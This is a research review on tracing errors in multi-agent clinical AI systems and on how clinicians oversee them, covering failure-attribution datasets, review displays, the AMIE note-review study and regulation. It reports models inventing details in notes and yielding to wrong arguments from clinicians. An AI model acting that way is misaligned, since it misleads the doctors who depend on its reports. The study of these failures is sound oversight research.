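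Repair experiments take work, so researchers have tried using a language model to read the log of a failed run and name the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset for this task. It contains 184 logs of 127 multi-agent systems failing to answer general real-world questions. Three experts read the logs and named the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their labels are therefore judgements about what would have repaired each run, not results of actual repairs. Labelling took about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

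The researchers tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The table averages the results for automatically generated and hand-built systems, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
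|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | **53.5%** | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | **14.2%** |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent that caused the error, but it was worse than guessing at identifying the step. The agent is easier to identify partly because one agent may act many times in a log. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

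The methods did better across many failures than on single ones. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure in the hand-built system. That result could help an engineer decide which component to improve, but it wouldn't help a doctor trace an error in one patient's case.

Those scores date from 2025, and newer methods are much better at identifying the step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compares its own method with reruns of ten earlier ones. The method works backwards from the final answer, following handoffs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur. The model then reads the steps found this way in detail, with a brief overview of the rest. The method had the highest overall step accuracy on both datasets. The table shows its results with the model GLM-5.3-Flash.

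| Logs | Average length | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated systems | 8.7 steps | 68.3% | 54.8% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 51.6 steps | 62.1% | 29.3% |
| LongRCA | 156.0 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The method identified the right step in 46.7% of the Who&When logs. The best earlier method reached 44.6% with the same model, a difference of only four logs. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead gave 46.2%. Logs from a clinical panel with a few specialists would probably most resemble the short logs, where the method still identified the wrong step almost half the time.

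When the same model received the complete log of every step, without the selection or the overview, its step accuracy on Who&When fell from 46.7% to 39.1%. A hospital that only saves the full log may therefore have the evidence it needs in a form that is hard to use.

For Who&When, the model also received the correct answer to the original question, which a doctor checking a doubtful diagnosis doesn't have. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) notes that without such feedback, even people may judge a failed run acceptable. Its 100 failed runs contained 391 errors but only 125 failures, so a reviewer who finds a mistake may not have found the one that mattered.

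*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that annotators can reasonably disagree about which step to label as faulty, because they have different ideas of how the system should have done the task. It records the share of annotators who chose each step rather than a single answer. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores. If most of the labelled mistakes come early, a program that always names an early step will score well without analysing what happened. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't corrected the steps their method names and rerun the systems, which is the test the definition calls for.

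### Medical traces

Some medical datasets label individual steps, but the labels mostly concern each step's quality. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations of models' diagnostic reasoning. The most common types included ending the search for information too soon and settling on a diagnosis too early. The labels give each error's type and severity, but not whether correcting it would have changed the diagnosis.

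*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) labels each step of a model's reasoning as factually sound or not, with a GPT model doing most of the labelling. A step that reasons validly from an earlier false premise doesn't count as an error. This rule helps with tracing because it separates a mistake from its consequences. But the reasoning may contain several false statements, and the labels don't show which of them led to the wrong answer.

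*ASCENT* (2026) tests diagnosis in stages and gives the model the correct record up to each stage, so a poor score at the third stage can't come from a mistake at the second. This is a fair way to find a weak component, but in real use a model's earlier mistakes carry into later stages, and the paper names this error propagation as a key caveat. The "best of breed" chain of Bedi and colleagues showed how misleading it can be to test components separately.

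### Compound opacity

Some radiologists argue that splitting the reasoning makes errors harder to trace. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) coined the term *compound opacity* in *Beyond Single Systems* for the difficulty of understanding several opaque agents that interact. A reader has to follow each agent's reasoning, what the agents passed to one another, how the system combined their outputs, and how later messages changed earlier opinions. The researchers argue that combining two agents that are each "80% interpretable" produces a system less interpretable than either.

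In one of their invented scenarios, five agents stage a lung cancer and recommend drugs instead of surgery. The CT agent reports three suspicious lymph nodes, but the PET agent finds limited activity in one of them. The staging agent reconciles the two findings using undocumented rules. The CT agent also reports a possible nodule in the lining of the lung, and the oncologist can't tell whether this uncertainty reached the later agents.

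The scenario usefully lists ways tracing can fail, but it doesn't show that a single model would be easier to trace. Several of the obstacles are missing records, such as an unstated threshold or an undocumented rule, which developers could supply. Others, such as the influence of particular training cases, would be just as hard to determine in a single network. If an end-to-end model had recommended "drugs, not surgery" directly from the scans, the oncologist would not have known that the two scans conflicted over a lymph node.

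Nobody has measured the effect either. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the warning about compound opacity but reports that no quantitative framework exists for it. A useful test would give reviewers failed cases from a split system and from a single model doing the same job, then compare how often they found the cause in each.

The objection is strongest for open-ended panels. If an orchestrator chooses specialists separately for each patient and they revise their opinions after reading one another's, one altered message can change everything that follows. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* warns that even developers may be unable to reconstruct such a decision. The lower accuracy on longer logs fits this concern, although those logs also differ in other ways. Salehi, Singh and colleagues (2025) write in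 *Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* that agents that communicate in ordinary language may be easier to follow than a single model, but that the system's overall complexity may cancel out this advantage.

The objection is much weaker when a system has a few fixed stages whose outputs people can check, as the retinal system does with its readable tissue map. *Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making* describes an eye-care system with separate stages for analysing images, retrieving medical knowledge, checking measurements and drawing a conclusion. Its developers say clinicians can retrace its calculations and the literature it cites. Clinicians could then redo a doubtful calculation or look up a citation without understanding the network that read the image.

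### What makes tracing feasible

When the steps run in a fixed order, it is clear which error came first, and an engineer can compare the same step across many patients. Many developers already build systems this way. Yi and colleagues cite a review in which 45% of the clinical multi-agent systems were sequential pipelines.

Reviewers also need outputs they can check against the source data. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* examined an agent that writes a statistical plan for clinical data and then a program to carry it out. In one set of runs, the program applied a boundary in the selection criteria too strictly and left out 184 cases. A person who knows the expected total can catch this without reading the agent's reasoning. The agent made the same mistake in every run of that set, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed it.

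Repair tests need reruns that give the same result when nothing has changed. In the same evaluation, one run used the programming language Python instead of R, and a measure of how well the analysis ranked patients' risk rose from 0.749 to 0.867. With variation like that, a correction can seem to work by luck. Suppose a panel that misdiagnosed a patient gets the case right in 6 of 20 reruns with no correction, and in 17 of 20 after an engineer corrects the blood report. The correction seems to help, but a single successful rerun would have been weak evidence, since 30% of reruns succeed without it. If developers can't make the system repeatable, they should report the success rates with and without the correction.

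Finally, the system has to record each step's input as well as its output. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced a set of failed runs that includes the agents' inputs and working context, and *TelemetrySuffBench* cites gains of up to 76.5% in tracing from these fuller records. For the breathless woman, the system would have to record the film itself or its identifier.

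## Whether clinicians find and correct errors this way

The sixth condition is that clinicians use the intermediate outputs well in the time they have. The fourth condition, that disagreement reaches the reader, partly depends on this too, because a doctor who has to search a long transcript for an objection may never see it. A few studies have given clinicians a system's findings, reasons or sources, but fewer have counted the errors the clinicians caught.

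### Making disagreement visible

*Within the MDT Room* (Kuai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MDTRoom, a display for reviewing a panel of language models as it debates a possible rare disease. Before building it, the researchers had eight clinicians try an existing panel, then interviewed them. Seven said that disagreement between the agents was useful to know about but hard to find. A cardiologist said that dissent interrupts the conversation in a real meeting of specialists, but that the transcript left conflicting views unmarked in neighbouring paragraphs. A specialist in laboratory medicine said that by the time she noticed a misread test, the agent had already based several suggestions on it.

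MDTRoom has separate panels for the patient's data, the discussion and the conflicts. Badges on each finding show which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis. If two agents use the same finding but reach different diagnoses, the finding gets a "Conflict" badge. The clinician can then ask those agents to reconsider, or send a correction to one of them.

Twelve people with clinical backgrounds each worked through two cases, one with MDTRoom and one with a single long transcript from the same kind of panel. They rated each display from 1 to 7. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two displays were equally good.

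| What participants rated | Transcript | MDTRoom | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following how agents' opinions changed | 3.75 | 6.17 | < .001 |
| Seeing why agents disagreed and what remained unresolved | 3.25 | 5.58 | .004 |
| Correcting one agent without restarting | 3.67 | 5.83 | .004 |
| Understanding the reasoning overall | 4.75 | 5.33 | .250 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | 5.42 | 5.67 | .531 |

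MDTRoom clearly made conflicts easier to follow. With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit on the measures in the last two rows. Participants also found MDTRoom less mentally demanding, but they rated their own performance at 4.67 with both displays.

These are all opinions about the display. Kuai and colleagues asked each participant for a working diagnosis but don't report how many were right. A clinician can understand a conflict and still resolve it wrongly. Ten of the 12 participants were 27 or younger. The transcript version also lacked several other features, including the separate panel of patient data and the means of correcting a single agent, so we can't tell from the ratings how much the conflict display contributed.

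The interviews suggest how the display could help. Nine participants said they began with the marked findings and judged those for themselves before reading the agents' interpretations. With the transcript, they had read the agents' reasoning first and then struggled to trace it back to the data.

Seven participants arrived with a diagnosis in mind and looked for agents that agreed or disagreed with it, which might be a good test of the diagnosis or just a way to collect support for it. When agents stop disagreeing, MDTRoom changes the badge to "Resolved", which the researchers say saves clinicians from reviewing the finding again. But if an agent has dropped a correct objection, the badge will direct clinicians away from the finding they most need to check.

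### Biased advice with explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues measured clinicians' decisions in an experiment published in JAMA in 2023, before most of the panels described here existed. They gave hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases and asked whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to MDedge, a medical news service, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

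Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they used a standard model with explanations. With a systematically biased model, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model made little difference; accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

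The explanations did contain evidence of the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model whose explanations highlighted low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, in patients over 80. A clinician had to notice the highlighted area, work out what it represented and decide to disregard it. A line of text reading "heart failure likely, because of low bone density" would probably be easier to reject, but the experiment did not include one.

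### Findings and sources that clinicians can check

Doctors seem to prefer explanations that name a clinical finding. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found six studies of these concept-based explanations. In the largest, with 46 participants across six hospitals, clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. For prostate scans, ten radiologists gave poor ratings to explanations that highlighted parts of the image. A separate study of seven radiologists found that interactive concept-based explanations improved understanding, trust and the accuracy of a standard risk score. The review concludes that the type of explanation matters at least as much as other factors, but comparing groups of ten and seven from differently designed studies is weak support for this.

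Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether clinicians return to the evidence when the AI is wrong. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, 56 medical students and doctors judged whether chest films showed fluid around the lungs. Each saw 24 films with an AI recommendation, and the researchers had deliberately made six of the recommendations wrong. Half the participants could open a card listing which region to check and what to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card gave no confidence score or additional diagnosis.

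When the recommendation was wrong, participants who had the card available looked at the film for longer and looked back and forth between it and the recommendation more often. This is encouraging, because a readable output can help only if the doctor compares it with the patient's data. However, Han and colleagues' main outcomes were eye movements, and a doctor can look at a film for longer and still misread it.

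Checking the evidence can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answer and citations and judged whether each citation supported it. They could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

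The table shows the cases in which following or resisting CORA could change the result.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had reason to pay attention to the citations, since CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the citations saw support in them, and on 65.8% when they did not. But physicians who had answered correctly usually gave up their answer when a wrong one seemed well supported. The numbers in that row are small, and the physicians decided for themselves what counted as support. Some may have seen support in a citation because they already found the answer convincing. An experiment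 that randomly assigned persuasive and unpersuasive citations would test whether the citations themselves changed physicians' answers.

Intermediate outputs could mislead in the same way. If the image specialist had also correctly reported that the breathless woman's heart was enlarged, a doctor who checked that finding against the film might have become more confident in the wrong diagnosis of heart failure.

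### How often clinicians follow a wrong answer

Studies report over-reliance in ways that are hard to compare. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after seeing AI advice in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of those (0.2% of all observations), they had adopted a wrong answer from the model. The model was wrong in only 120 observations, so these 12 were 10% of the cases in which it could have misled them this way. The 10% figure is more useful to a hospital whose patients or scanners might cause more model errors.

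The result also depends on who decides which answers are wrong. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) studied 51 people reading medical images with AI help. The over-reliance rate was 15.6% on all 50 images when judged by the original labels, and 7.8% on the 27 unambiguous images when judged by independent radiologists. Part of the drop may come from leaving out the ambiguous images. In every case of over-reliance on the 27 images, the participant accepted the AI's failure to detect an abnormality. A list of positive findings would give the reader little help with these errors, because the missed abnormality would not be listed.

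*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials of doctors working with language models, which give another reason for caution. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on treatment and further care but took longer. The third, published in 2026, tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion, and both uses improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. Neither the second nor the third trial showed that a doctor with AI was necessarily better than the AI alone. If the doctors had kept the model's right answers and corrected even some of its wrong ones, they should have outperformed it.

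### Reviewing an AI's notes before the patient sees them

Google has tested a process in which a physician reviews several intermediate outputs before any diagnosis or individual advice reaches the patient. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE, the company's experimental diagnostic system, that must not give patients either one itself. One agent interviews the patient by text, and another checks each of its replies and removes any advice. A third drafts a message to the patient and writes a note with four parts: what the patient reports, the objective findings, the possible diagnoses with reasons, and a plan.

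The reviewing physician sees the note beside the full transcript and can edit any part of the note before sending the message or asking for a follow-up consultation. In the study, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed the notes without knowing whether AMIE or a human clinician had taken the history.

The reviewers accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios (93.3%). They still thought that about 40% of sections across the notes from AMIE and human clinicians needed edits likely to matter clinically. The figure for AMIE's plans was 50%.

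Independent physicians then compared AMIE's diagnoses before and after editing. Going by the paper's percentages, the edits improved the diagnoses in four scenarios, made them worse in 13 and left their quality unchanged in 43. The edits may have improved so few diagnoses because AMIE's leading diagnosis was already correct in 81.7% of scenarios. The reviewers and the independent physicians may also have disagreed about what a good note should contain. Even so, the study provides no evidence that reviewing the notes made the diagnoses more accurate.

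Review seems to have worked better for factual errors. AMIE's notes sometimes did not match the conversation. In one case it missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer can find such a mistake by comparing the note with the transcript, and Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. That finding comes from a qualitative reading of the edits, so it doesn't provide a detection rate.

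Reviewers often deleted AMIE's reasons for its list of diagnoses because the notes were long. They may have read the reasons first and found them useful, but the next doctor to open the note would not have seen them.

Reviewing AMIE's work took about 60% of the time a physician needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. It took slightly longer than reviewing human clinicians' notes, probably because AMIE wrote more. Stutz and Harris (2025), in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, add that reviewers found the work mentally demanding. A busy clinic would presumably want to cut that time, and could easily do so by skipping the transcript.

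AMIE has since spoken to real patients in a primary care clinic, but a physician supervised each conversation live by video call and screen sharing (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026). The study therefore doesn't show how well a physician who only reads the note afterwards would catch errors.

### When the clinician misleads the system

A doctor who corrects a concept bottleneck model overwrites a number, and the model recalculates. To correct a language model, she has to write an instruction or an argument, which the model may accept, ignore or simply repeat. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 61 difficult published cases and 21 versions of eight models. Each model first diagnosed the case alone, then received it again with a clinician's list of possible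 diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

When the list came from an expert and included the right diagnosis, all 21 models did better. The share of answers that included the right diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of the gain came from models copying it from the list. When the list left out the right diagnosis, that share fell by an average of 5.4 points, and 14 of the 21 models did significantly worse. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points.

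Agreement between doctor and system is hard to interpret because seeing the doctor's list can change the system's own. Before seeing the expert's list, the models shared at least three possible diagnoses with it in 65.8% of runs. Afterwards they did so in 93.5%. A doctor who types in her suspicion and then reads a similar list may take it for independent support, when it is partly her own opinion repeated. One MDTRoom participant said that giving an agent her interpretation of a disputed finding strengthened both the agent's later reasoning and her own confidence. That is useful if her interpretation was right, but she would have had the same experience if it was wrong.

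Lopez and colleagues also argued against the models' final choices. When a model had chosen wrongly, they gave it an argument for the right diagnosis, and when it had chosen correctly, they gave it an argument for a plausible wrong one.

| Model | Wrong model accepted the right argument | Right model accepted the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5, no extended reasoning | 86% | 46% |
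| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3-80B, extended reasoning | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o accepted nearly every argument, good or bad, so a doctor could easily correct or mislead it. GPT-5 with extended reasoning resisted bad arguments but also rejected about three in four good ones. Both patterns are a problem for a system whose safety depends on doctors' corrections. These were single models, so the results don't show how a panel would respond if a doctor corrected only one specialist. Newer models may also behave differently.

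It seems sensible for the doctor to ask for the system's opinion before giving her own, to save that answer for comparison, and to tell the model when she is unsure. In three of the models, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" recovered most or all of the right diagnoses lost to a misleading list, while keeping the benefit of an expert list.

### What the law asks for

Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One requirement is that the developer intends the software to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on them.

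The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals such as heart tracings. A retinal scan system or a concept bottleneck model for breast ultrasound therefore wouldn't qualify, however readable its outputs were. A system that works from written notes, such as the headache system, is more likely to qualify.

A bare list of specialist outputs would probably not be enough, because a doctor who reads "Cardiologist: heart failure likely" would still need to know the basis for that conclusion. The headache specialists come closer because each quotes the patient's description, but a doctor would also need to see the rule each one applied. The thunderclap specialist's rule, for example, includes pain that takes up to an hour to peak, while the international classification requires a peak in under a minute. And if the final step did not use the specialists' reports, those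 reports do not explain its recommendation.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, override it and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Article 14 doesn't specifically require intermediate outputs, though they might help a developer comply.

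Neither provision requires clinicians to catch a minimum share of errors. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they worked. Her experiment suggests that giving clinicians something to review is a poor substitute for testing whether they find the mistakes.

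### The trial that is missing

None of these studies compares how many errors clinicians catch when they see the same answers with and without specialist outputs. The materials in the MDTRoom study come close to what this comparison would need, but both groups of screens showed the agents' opinions. Han and colleagues planted errors, but their card gave advice on checking a film instead of showing separate findings that could contradict one another.

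A suitable trial would give every doctor access to the original film, blood results and notes. One group would see only the system's answer and its confidence, a second would also see the specialist outputs, and a third would see those outputs with contradictions marked. The researchers would plant errors at known steps and measure how many the doctors caught.

Researchers who plant errors avoid the common arguments about which answers were wrong. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), agreement between two human raters on whether clinicians had made errors was only 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. Researchers planting errors would still need independent experts to confirm that the original findings were correct before changing any.

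The errors should include some that a split display makes visible and some that it could hide.

| Planted error | What the specialist outputs show |
|---|---|
| The image specialist misreads the film | A contradiction with the blood result |
| The system retrieves another patient's film | The same contradiction, with a different cause |
| The synthesis step ignores a correct objection | The objection, above a wrong answer |
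| All the specialists make the same mistake | Agreement on the wrong answer |
| The system never calls a specialist that was needed | No output from that specialist |

Splitting the reasoning should help most with the first three. It may do harm in the fourth, because several matching opinions could reassure a doctor who would have questioned a single answer. The fifth tests whether doctors notice that something is missing.

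The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which clinicians unknowingly received faulty explanations, made by randomly pairing patient features with the wrong contributions to the recommended dose. Random faults may be easier to spot than a system's own mistakes, so it would be better to copy errors from logs of failed cases. Some errors should come from difficult cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* notes that breast lesions hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI, so a trial with only easy images would probably overstate how many errors doctors catch in practice.

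Such a trial need not be enormous. Suppose doctors catch half of the errors when they see only the answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%, researchers would need about 170 planted errors per group. In each half of Han and colleagues' experiment, 28 participants saw six cases of wrong advice each, for a total of 168. The trial would need more than 170 errors per group, however, because results from the same doctor are not independent. If errors were as rare as in a good system, each doctor would see only one or two, so the trial would need many more doctors.

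The researchers should also record the time taken, whether the doctor identified the faulty step, and how often she rejected a right answer. Counting rejected right answers could reverse the result. Suppose a system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 patients. If the split display raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 65%, doctors catch 15 more errors. But if it also raises the share of right answers they reject from 5% to 8%, they reject 27 more right answers. That may be acceptable if each rejection only leads to a repeat blood test, but not if it delays urgent treatment.
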